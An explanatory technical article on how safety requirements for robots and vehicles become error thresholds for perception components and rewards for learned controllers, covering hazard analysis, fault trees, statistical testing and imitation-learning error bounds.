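# Turning safety requirements into rewards for learned controllers

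## Background: safety requirements, learned components and rewards

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the program to increase its total reward. Engineers use this method for robots, drones and vehicles whose control rules are hard to write by hand. These machines can hurt people, so their builders have to set safety requirements. A safety requirement is a statement of what the machine must do or avoid, and how reliably, derived from an analysis of what could go wrong.

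Safety requirements are difficult to apply to a learned component because nobody programs it line by line. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts this among the main obstacles to using machine learning where safety matters, and distinguishes two cases. For an object detector, which finds things such as pedestrians in camera images, it calls the specification "relatively straightforward". The specification commonly becomes a threshold on the probability of error. For a controller, engineers must translate the safety and performance requirements into the reward signals that reinforcement learning uses. The paper covers this point in one sentence and leaves open what a threshold can specify, how requirements become training signals, and what gets lost in the process.

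### Where a safety requirement comes from

The obvious requirement for a small delivery robot that drives on pavements and crosses streets is that it must not hit people. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant in Tempe has sued Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its robots knocked her to the ground in autumn 2023.

Yet "must not hit people" is too narrow. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply to avoid it, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot struck no pedestrian, so it did not violate a requirement that covers only contact between robots and pedestrians.

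Engineers try to catch such omissions with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which a system can cause harm. One common method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team of experts takes each thing the system should do and runs through a list of guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little". For example, the robot could run into someone if it brakes too little, or a cyclist behind could run into it if it brakes too much.

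System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backwards from losses to the system states that could lead to them. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to a simulated package-delivery drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning. The losses range from death or injury to mission failure. One hazard is flying too close to an obstacle, from which the paper derives a system-level constraint that the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres away. In STPA, a hazard must be a system state that leads to a loss in some worst-case surroundings, and it cannot be a state the system needs to enter to do its job. By that definition, the Tallinn hazard would be something like "the robot is in the roadway while traffic has right of way", whether or not anyone is walking in front of the robot.

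Their list also includes the drone failing to reach its destination. This belongs in a safety analysis because a robot that never leaves the depot hits nobody but is useless. Requirements for a controller nearly always include both things to avoid and things to get done, and the two conflict.

Next, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, since no moving machine is free of risk. Dong and colleagues collect several principles that regulators already use. British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing any further reduction against its cost. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the robot, the comparison might be a courier on a bicycle. They think average human performance is a promising yardstick for many learning-based systems. It still leaves a wide choice of targets, since those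 that researchers have studied for self-driving cars range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer.

Car makers who follow the standard ISO 26262 sort hazards into risk classes. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes a procedure in which analysts rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well the people involved could still avert harm). The three ratings together determine the risk class. For example, an event in the mildest injury class that people can hardly control gets an A if its exposure rating is the second highest, and the stricter B if it is the highest. Every event above the bottom risk class gets a safety goal, and all later safety requirements derive from these goals.

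The last step is to divide the risk among the components, usually with a fault tree, a diagram that links component failures to a system failure through logic gates. As an invented example, suppose the robot's operator accepts one struck pedestrian per million crossings. A strike could happen if the camera system misses the pedestrian, the controller drives on despite the camera system's report, or the brakes fail. Any one of these failures is enough, so the tree joins them with an OR gate, and because they are rare, their probabilities roughly add. The operator might allow 0.4 per million for the camera system, 0.4 for the controller and 0.2 for the brakes.

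The system's architecture changes these shares. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that less may be required of the learned component if other components provide redundancy or a human can step in. If a second sensor catches 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the camera system misses, the camera system may miss 40 per million crossings instead of 0.4. That 99% rate must be measured on the pedestrians the camera system misses, because darkness or fog could make both sensors miss the same people.

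Exposure matters too. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contains a worked example for the vision system of an automatic emergency brake, with a total budget δ of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. That is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous driving. The budget is split across failure modes so that

Σ ωᵢ δᵢ ≤ δ

where δᵢ is the limit for failure mode i and ωᵢ is the weight for how often the system meets the conditions in question. A mode with a weight of 0.01 uses up only a hundredth of its own limit, so a rare condition can have a looser limit than a common one.

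The camera system and the controller have the same number in the robot's fault tree. Engineers can at least start by comparing the camera system's number with error rates on test data, but it is much less clear what they should measure for the controller, because the two components do different things.

### Perception components and policies

A perception component uses sensor readings to estimate something about the world, such as that a pedestrian is four metres ahead and walking left. Another part of the robot then decides how to respond. The pedestrian either was or was not there when the camera took the picture, so a person can later check the recorded images and mark each estimate right or wrong.

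A policy is the learned rule inside a controller that turns what the controller observes into an action, such as "slow down by half a metre per second". What the robot observes next depends on the action it has just taken. If it brakes late, a second later it is in the road and may have no good action left, whereas if it had braked early it would be at the kerb and could still choose any of its actions. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, conclude that such a component is more closely tied to the whole system's behaviour than one trained on labelled examples, and that its safety requirements will therefore overlap with the system's.

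The Tallinn crash involved both perception and control. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, Starship attributed the crossing to a misread signal, which it blamed on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle lights. On the company's account, perception failed. But the robot also had to act on the misreading by driving onto the road ahead of an approaching bus, and a controller that gave more weight to the bus might have waited.

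Engineers cannot always separate the two so clearly. Senczyszyn and colleagues contrast traditional control systems, where engineers can verify the perception, path planning and motor control modules separately, with policies that learn to go directly from observations to actions. Such a policy may contain no intermediate estimate of the pedestrian's position, so there would be nothing to apply an error threshold to.

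### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning needs the control problem to be written in a standard mathematical form, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state *s*. For the robot, the state consists of its own position and speed, the colour of the light, and where the people and vehicles are. The controller chooses an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), called the transition probability, and the controller receives a reward *r*, which is a number. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

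A real controller seldom has access to the full state. For example, the robot's sensors cannot detect a child behind a parked van. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses *s* for either a state or an observation. This is common and convenient, but the difference matters for safety because an observation can leave out a hazard such as the child.

The policy, written π, gives for each state a probability for each possible action. Running it from start to finish produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in one delivery. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with later rewards scaled down:

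G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, often just below 1. At γ = 1, every reward counts in full, however many steps away it is. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent.

Suppose the robot gets −1 for every second on the road and +100 on delivery, without discounting. A delivery that takes 60 seconds returns 40, and one that takes 90 seconds returns 10. The quicker trip earns 30 more, regardless of how the robot saved the time.

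Because the policy and the world both involve chance, the same policy earns different returns on different days. Training therefore aims at the average. In symbols, the best policy is

π* = arg max E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | π ]

that is, the policy π for which the expected discounted sum of rewards is highest. In practice an algorithm runs the current policy many times, records which actions led to higher returns than expected, makes those actions more probable, and repeats. For their drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm of this type, for 20 million time steps. It trains two neural networks side by side, one that selects actions and one that estimates the return to expect, against which the algorithm judges those actions. Training of this kind finds a policy with a high expected return. It does not guarantee the highest one.

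### What training responds to

The algorithm does not use the list of safety requirements at any step of that procedure. Imrie and colleagues write that standard reinforcement learning "does not inherently account for the safety of intermediate decisions". Senczyszyn and colleagues observe that the reward function "implicitly defines all objectives, including safety", so whoever writes the reward is responsible for including safety in it.

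Besides shaping the reward, engineers can add constraints on the policy, such as a limit on accumulated violations. They can also build a requirement into the environment, which is everything outside the policy that determines what happens after an action. If the motors cut out at 6 kilometres per hour, no policy can drive the robot faster, whatever the reward. A requirement that is absent from the reward, the constraints and the environment has no influence on training, so a policy that meets it does so by coincidence.

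Bensalem and colleagues note that established safety standards such as ISO 26262 concentrate on hazards from malfunctions, while the newer ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, because of performance limits or an incomplete specification. A camera system that misreads a traffic light under street lighting, for example, has reached a performance limit. A reward that leaves out part of the requirement is an incomplete specification, and the better the training works, the more thoroughly the policy may exploit the omission.

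Suppose the robot's designers keep the reward of −1 per second and +100 on delivery, and subtract 1,000 whenever the robot touches a pedestrian. Their simulator includes buses, whose drivers always brake in time. Crossing on red therefore brings no penalty and saves the wait at the light, so a policy that crosses on red earns a higher return than one that waits. Adding standing passengers to the simulated buses would not affect training unless falls caused by the braking also changed the reward or counted against a constraint.

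## How an error threshold is set for a perception component

If a second sensor catches 99 per cent of the camera system's misses, the camera system is allowed to miss up to 40 pedestrians per million crossings. Engineers can't compare this limit directly with a test result, because a test set consists of pictures, not crossings. To convert it, they need to know how often a pedestrian is in the robot's way and how many chances the camera system has to detect each one.

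### From crossings to pictures

Suppose a pedestrian is in the robot's path on one crossing in 100. A million crossings then contain 10,000 encounters, and the camera system may miss 40 of them, or 0.4 per cent. Suppose also that the camera takes five pictures before it is too late to stop, and that one sighting is enough to make the robot brake. The system then fails only if it misses the pedestrian in all five pictures. If p is the miss rate per picture,

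p⁵ = 0.004, so p ≈ 0.33

The camera system is allowed to miss the pedestrian in a third of its pictures. This limit looks absurdly generous, and it is that high because the multiplication assumes misses are independent, so that a miss in one picture makes a miss in the next no more likely. At the other extreme, misses are perfectly correlated, and a system that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat once will miss them in every picture. Five pictures are then no more useful than one, and the limit drops to 0.4 per cent.

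*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives an error threshold for an aircraft system that looks for No Entry signs during taxiing and alerts the crew. Loss of the alert is a minor hazard, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the detector misses. An average flight passes two signs, so the allowed probability of a miss is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

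The number of chances comes from the aircraft's speed. At 30 knots, it covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. Detection starts at up to 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. In that time the detector processes 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the detector misses 7 or more:

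P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This probability reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The formula again assumes independence, and Pai acknowledges that successive video images violate this assumption. Pai argues that it is used only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on real, correlated sequences. This argument holds for the requirement on whole signs, but it doesn't justify the figure for single images. A detector that misses every image of one sign in ten also has a miss rate of 0.1 per image, but it fails 500 times as often as the target allows.

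### The operational profile

A miss rate also depends on which pictures go into it. Software engineers use the term operational profile for the probability of each input in actual use. Bensalem and colleagues use it to define the generalisation error of a network N:

G = Σₓ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} · O(x)

Here f(x) is the right answer for input x, and O(x) is the probability of that input in use. The 0-1 loss, 1{…}, equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, so it counts every error the same. The sum is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

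Suppose the robot's camera system misses 0.2 per cent of pedestrians by day and 2 per cent after dark. If a tenth of the encounters happen after dark, G is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0038, or 0.38 per cent, just inside the limit of 0.4 per cent. In winter, when perhaps four encounters in ten happen after dark, the same network has an error of 0.92 per cent, more than twice the limit.

IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, includes a measure called the probability of failure on demand. This is the probability that a safety function fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when it has to work. Bensalem and colleagues point out that G is the same quantity. If O(x) is the probability that a demand presents input x, and a failure means a wrong output, then the probability of failure is the sum of O(x) over the inputs that produce wrong outputs. G equals this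 probability only with the 0-1 loss. If the loss were the distance between the pedestrian's estimated and true positions, G would be an average error in metres.

A trained network always produces the same output for the same input, but Pai explains that it can have a failure probability because nobody knows which input will arrive next. In the robot's fault tree, a demand is an encounter with a pedestrian, so x has to stand for all five pictures together. If x is a single picture, G is the miss rate per picture, and engineers still have to convert it to a rate per encounter.

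### What makes a threshold workable

The formula needs a right answer f(x) for every input. For pedestrian detection, people can usually supply one by drawing a box around the person, but they have to agree on what counts as a correct detection. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a simulated emergency brake, counts a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. In some of its test images, the detector found the pedestrian but drew a box of the wrong size. These detections count as errors, although braking would have been the right response.

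The inputs also must not depend on the component's earlier outputs. When engineers replay a recorded drive, the next picture is the same whether or not the detector found the pedestrian in the last one, so they can label a set of pictures once and run every new version of the detector on it. A controller's actions, by contrast, change what it observes next.

Developers who keep adjusting a detector to improve its score on the same images may fit it to the peculiarities of those images. The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues therefore separates the data for development and internal testing from the data for final verification. For SMIRK, engineers who had no part in developing the detector verified it on images the developers had never used.

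### How many tests a threshold needs

Suppose a detector makes no errors in n independent tests. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. To support a target of 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 tests without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 47,000 tests in total.

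Showing that the camera system meets the robot's limit of 0.4 per cent takes 750 encounters without a miss. Without the second sensor, the limit would be 0.004 per cent, and the test would take 75,000 such encounters. At one encounter per 100 crossings, the engineers would need 7.5 million crossings, unless they staged encounters or selected them from recordings. Redundancy therefore makes the camera system's requirement easier to test as well as easier to meet.

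The tests have to be independent, so pictures from the same drive can't each count as a separate test. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined how this affects the evidence from two widely used driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, using detectors for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Their target limited false detections but not misses. To meet it, the system discarded detections above a certain level of uncertainty. When they counted each continuous recording as one test, neither dataset was large enough to show that the system met any of their target limits.

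When they counted every frame in the same data as a test, they also found that some cut-offs that met the limit at close range or in clear weather failed to meet it at long range or in rain. Counting frames overstates how certain this finding is, but the finding fits the arithmetic of the operational profile, in which a result from one set of conditions needs checking before anyone relies on it in another. The cut-offs that still met the limit when the range or weather changed also discarded most of the correct detections.

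### Requirements in AMLAS and SMIRK

In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing must, at 50 metres, identify people on or close to the crossing in their correct position. They turn this into performance requirements that the detector identify the presence of a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and determine positions to within 5 pixels. They also add robustness requirements, such as identifying people whatever their pose. The example includes no calculation deriving 0.93 from an acceptable risk.

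The developers of SMIRK adopted that 93 per cent and then checked through testing that it was good enough for their system. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. A radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, and the detector then has to decide from camera images whether it is a pedestrian. A second network filters out objects that look unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The verification set contained 208,884 images, with these results:

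| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the filter, the detector produces too many false detections. The filter solves this but also rejects real pedestrians, which raises the miss rate within 50 metres almost eighteenfold. Under a limit on misses alone, the detector without the filter would have scored better, and the car would have braked for more cones. The safety case rates needless braking as potentially fatal, and the driver could do almost nothing to counteract it.

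For the last row, the written requirement is that 99 per cent of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, so at most 1 per cent may contain two or more. The results use a limit of 3 per cent instead. The complete system meets that limit but fails at 1 per cent.

The developers also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity and braked in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed down when it hit them. The perception component had met its requirements, but the car was too close to stop in time.

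### Misses that come together

Misses can be concentrated in one kind of image. In SMIRK's internal tests on a separate set of 139,526 images, the detector missed 191 pedestrians, 169 of them in the 778 images where the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture. It missed 22 per cent of the pedestrians in those images, compared with 0.14 per cent overall. These misses matter because an emergency brake particularly needs to detect pedestrians who are just stepping into view.

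The same tests can be used to check whether the detector's misses are independent. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 0.17 per cent of pedestrians. If those misses were independent, about 3 of the 101,564 five-image runs would contain two or more misses, but the developers found 216 such runs.

Whether a run of misses matters depends on the rest of the system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle, with a tracker that keeps a record of objects the detector has already found. The tracker loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. If the detector missed each image independently with probability 0.1, the probability of 14 misses in a row from any given image would be 10⁻¹⁴. If one vehicle in a thousand had a colour or shape that the detector never detected, crashes could be far more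 common even with a far lower miss rate per image.

SMIRK's rule on five-image runs is a sensible response because it limits errors that don't show up in the average. Engineers can go further by setting the threshold on whole encounters, which accounts for dependence within an encounter. They then have fewer tests to count, as Patel and Jung found.

### Misses that matter more than others

The 0-1 loss gives every error the same weight, but some errors have worse consequences than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 is less serious than reading it as 70. SMIRK's separate limits for 50 and 80 metres are a simple way to allow for such differences. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that accounts for an object's speed, distance and size, and the damage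 a collision could cause.

Another approach is to calculate the consequences of each perception error. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) starts with a fixed controller and a rough model of perception errors. It treats the problem as a Markov decision process in which the "action" is the perception error ε. For each state s and error ε, it calculates a risk ρ(s, ε), the future cost if perception makes that error now and the controller acts on it. The risk can be an average over all possible futures or only over the worst ones.

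One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If it leans by 0.2 radians and perception reports 0.4, the controller pushes it back in the right direction. If perception reports 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors measure 0.2 radians, so an ordinary training loss treats them alike. Corso and colleagues add the risk to that loss:

L_R = L + λρ(s, ŝ − s)

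where ŝ is the estimated state and λ sets how much the risk counts. They also collect more training data from the states in which errors matter most, using the weight

w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

which is the difference between the worst possible error and no error. States in which the pendulum will fall whatever perception reports get a low weight, because accuracy there cannot help.

They then applied both methods to a camera system that detects other aircraft, and tested it in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took avoiding action. Compared with ordinary training, the new training data alone reduced near collisions by 33 per cent, and both methods together reduced them by 37 per cent. The new loss alone helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from choosing training pictures that concentrated on moments when there was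 just enough time to avoid a collision.

Corso and colleagues caution that their method does not guarantee safety and that such systems still need testing. The method also assumes that errors depend only on the present state, which rules out perception systems that combine information over time, such as trackers. Because the risk depends on the controller, a new controller can change which errors matter.

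Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a detector on what happened to a simulated car that relied on it. They treated each image as a state and the detector's boxes as actions. They scored each drive against four rules, which covered collisions, insufficient distance, unnecessary braking and lack of progress. The collision score was the square of the car's speed, since a faster impact does more harm. If a wrong detection led to a violation, they substituted the correct box in training and gave it a weight that grew with the severity of the violation. Under certain assumptions about other traffic, their controller breaks none of the rules when perception is perfect, so they could attribute violations to perception.

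Fan and colleagues compared this detector with one trained only for accuracy, on a map that neither had trained on. The total violation score fell from 106 to 76 in clear weather and from 479 to 129 in fog, although training had included no fog. In clear weather, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.84 for objects ahead in the car's own lane, which the rules cover, and fell from 0.66 to 0.58 for all others. The safer detector could therefore look worse on a plain average over objects. The gains are large, but they report no spread across repeated training runs, and a mixture of both kinds of training barely improved the clear-weather score.

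Later work has pursued the same idea with different tools. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a training loss that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. If a detector places a truck too far away, the car may brake too late, whereas placing it too near makes the car brake early. Adding this loss to a system that learns perception and planning together cut its collision rate by nearly 30 per cent. The paper also reports how strongly two detector scores correlated with collision rates in simulation: 0.70 for mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, and 0.93 for a score that penalises boxes that leave the near side of an object uncovered. *MonoMPC* (2025) applies the idea to a robot that navigates with a single camera. The robot learns how uncertain its predictions should be from whether they lead to correct estimates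 of collision risk.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) leaves the detector unchanged and modifies what the controller receives. The method works out which true states could have produced the detector's output and passes the riskiest one to the controller. For a car following a lane, this is the position furthest from the centre. The paper proves that the corrected system stays within its safe set of states as long as the detector's errors stay within the assumed range. Engineers still have to establish that range and how often the errors fall outside it, so they need an error threshold here too.

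## Why a per-decision error rate does not specify a controller

An error threshold works for the robot's camera system because every input has a right answer and no input depends on earlier outputs, but neither condition holds for a controller.

Suppose the robot's operator required the controller to choose a wrong action on at most one step in 10,000. To test this, engineers would have to define which actions are wrong and collect a representative set of states. They would also have to show that a controller within the limit rarely hits anyone. All three tasks are much harder for a controller than for a camera system.

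### Several acceptable actions

When a pedestrian is four metres ahead, the robot could stop, slow down until the person has passed, or steer behind them. All three may be safe, so no single one is the right answer. Engineers can instead count an error whenever the controller's action differs from that of an expert, such as a skilled human operator. Stopping where the expert slowed down then counts as an error, even when stopping is safe.

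*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives this as one reason open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. An open-loop test scores a controller's planned actions against a recorded drive, without carrying them out. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the controller's actions determine what happens next.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven driving systems on open-loop and closed-loop tests. The system whose planned paths were closest to the human driver's had the second-worst closed-loop score, and the rank correlation between the two measures was a weak −0.36, though seven systems are too few to rule out a stronger link. A different open-loop score, which checks plans for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with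 closed-loop scores across eight systems. Such a score can help engineers choose between systems, but it doesn't show how often the best one will crash.

Steering angles and speeds can also take any value, so if the expert steers at 12 degrees and the controller at 12.01, the 0-1 loss counts an error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that more data does not solve this. In the paper's example, a learner with n perfect samples of a gradually changing function can get within about 1/n of the right values, yet its expected 0-1 error is still 100 per cent. Engineers could allow a tolerance of half a degree, but a safe tolerance depends on the situation and is wider on an empty pavement than beside a kerb.

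### States that the test data do not cover

If the controller brakes later than the expert did, the robot is slightly further forward at the next step, and the recording contains no picture from that position and no expert action for it. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) identifies this as where learning from an expert breaks the usual machine learning assumption that training and test data come from the same source. A new controller reaches states the expert did not, and retraining it changes which states it reaches, so a test set that suited one version may not suit the next.

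*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured the effect on 269 junction turns in simulators reconstructed from real drives. Starting from states that a human driver had reached, four leading driving models planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully. When the same models drove the car themselves, they passed only 9 to 68 per cent of the turns, although the rule for passing was more lenient. Inside junctions, one model's plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3 per cent of frames when they started from the human driver's states, and in 12 per cent when they started from states the model had reached itself.

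The consequences of an error also depended on where it happened. In one of the simulators, four models passed 87 to 91 per cent of stretches of straight road but only 33 to 56 per cent of turns of the same length. On a straight road, the models usually steered back after drifting. At a junction, a small error in direction could make them fail the turn. Gao and colleagues chose turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry. When the rotation was towards a model's weaker side, between a fifth and a third of the turns failed, depending on the model. Rotating the car the other way caused no failures, and moving it 5 centimetres sideways caused one in 176 runs.

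### Two controllers over 1,000 steps

A collision usually results from a sequence of actions. Even if engineers could label every action, they would still need to know what each error leads to. Two hypothetical controllers might each run for 1,000 steps, for example by making 50 decisions a second during a 20-second crossing.

Controller A departs from the expert on 5 per cent of steps, or about 50 times per crossing. It brakes a little early or drifts a few centimetres, but it always recovers and never crashes.

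Controller B departs from the expert on 0.01 per cent of steps, and every departure is fatal. The probability that it crashes during a crossing is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent. Its error rate is 500 times lower than A's, and it meets the operator's limit of one wrong action in 10,000. A fails that limit by a wide margin, although A is the one that should be on the street.

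The operator could set a stricter limit. The robot's fault tree allows the controller 0.4 struck pedestrians per million crossings. If every departure might be fatal, the limit on departures would have to be 0.4 per million divided by the 1,000 steps in a crossing, or 4 per 10 billion steps. By the rule of three, showing that a controller meets this limit would take 7.5 billion steps without a departure. That is 7.5 million crossings, the same number needed to test the collision limit directly, so the stricter limit saves no testing, and A still fails it.

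Real controllers fall between A and B. In *Where to Look* (2026), an AI model had to reach a target viewpoint in about 30 successive decisions. It chose the expected action 72.1 per cent of the time on recorded steps but reached the target in only 9.4 per cent of episodes. The success rate would have been 0.721³⁰, or about 0.005 per cent, if every wrong choice had been fatal and independent of the others, and 100 per cent if every wrong choice had been harmless. The per-step figure is compatible with almost any success rate because it does not show which errors the model can recover from.

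Some harms also build up without any single wrong step. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle whose cargo is at substantial risk after about 20 time steps in unsafe zones, even though the later steps are no worse than the first. They conclude that engineers should judge such a controller on sequences of steps, since safe behaviour is hard to define for individual state-action pairs.

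### How errors compound

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses the expert's recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, as in training a detector. Researchers have therefore worked out in detail what a per-step error rate implies for a whole run.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer in a racing game from recordings of a person driving. Its errors on unseen recordings were nearly as low as on the training data, yet it left the road three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed this. After a small steering error, the car was closer to the edge than the person had ever driven. The images there were unlike those in the training data, so another error was more likely.

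Ross and Bagnell derived a limit on the damage. Suppose a run has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t, in states that the expert reaches, and let ε be the average of these probabilities. The argument, in outline, is this:

1. Until its first disagreement, the policy is in the states the expert would have reached, so it costs no more than the expert.
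2. The probability that it has disagreed by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which cannot exceed εT.
3. After a disagreement, the policy may be in states that the data do not cover. In the worst case, every remaining step costs the full 1.

The extra cost at each step is therefore at most εT. Adding this up over T steps gives

extra cost ≤ T × εT = εT²

If the policy's actions had no effect on later states, it would make εT errors on average. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.01 per cent, that is 0.1 errors, whereas the bound for actions that do affect later states allows an extra cost of up to 100.

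Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the extra loss can grow with the square of T in some problems. Controller B is an example. If every step after a crash counts as lost, B loses about 48 steps per run on average, because it crashes in 9.5 per cent of runs and a crash loses about half the run. This loss is about half the bound because a steady error rate spreads the crashes evenly over the run. Bagnell adds that T should stand for how long one mistake can keep causing others, which may be much shorter than the run.

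Ross and colleagues also give a bound that includes recovery. This time, ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. Suppose the policy makes one departure and the expert then takes over. Let u be the most that such a departure can add to the total cost. To compare the policy with the expert, they imagine a series of runs in which the policy controls the first step, then the first two, and so on, with the expert finishing each run. Each run differs from the previous one in a single decision, which adds at most uε on average. After T decisions, the total is

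extra cost ≤ uTε

If each of controller A's departures delays it by one step, u is 1 and the bound is 50. For controller B, u can be as high as 1,000, which gives a bound of 100. B has the lower error rate but the higher bound, because u includes the consequences of each error.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to reduce errors in the states the policy itself reaches. The current policy drives, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those states, and training continues on all the data collected so far. In the racing game, this cut failures to nearly zero per lap with the same number of expert examples.

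DAgger also helped with turns at junctions. Gao and colleagues trained a lane-keeping model first on recorded drives and then with DAgger. In the simulator used for training, its pass rate rose from 19 to 51 per cent after the first stage and to 76 per cent after the second. Without the examples from the policy's own states, the final pass rates were 9 to 15 percentage points lower across the three simulators. Even with them, the model failed about a quarter of the turns in its best simulator.

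### When the horizon penalty disappears

The T² bound starts from an average error per step. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that starts from whole runs. The learner chooses, from a set Π of candidate policies, the one that gives the highest probability to all the expert's recorded actions. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with n recorded runs the loss of reward is, up to a constant and with high probability, at most

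R × log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of candidates and R is the highest total reward a run can earn. The number of steps does not appear. It can return through R, if every step earns a reward, or through |Π|, if each step needs its own policy.

This is compatible with the older bound. For policies without randomness, the method controls D, the probability that the learned policy departs from the expert at any point in a run. If each run with a departure contains only one, the error rate per step is D/T. The T² bound then gives T² × D/T = TD, which is the same as RD when each step can earn up to 1. The gain comes from showing how small D becomes with more data. D is still a poor measure of controller A, which never crashes but departs from the expert in practically every run, so its D is close to 1.

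The result also assumes that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly. This is often impossible for a robot, for example when the human expert can see a child whom the robot's sensors miss. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behaviour cloning got markedly worse as runs got longer when the learner could not match the expert. Earlier experiments with matching candidates had found little such effect, so the paper suggests that the mismatch matters more than a shortage of data.

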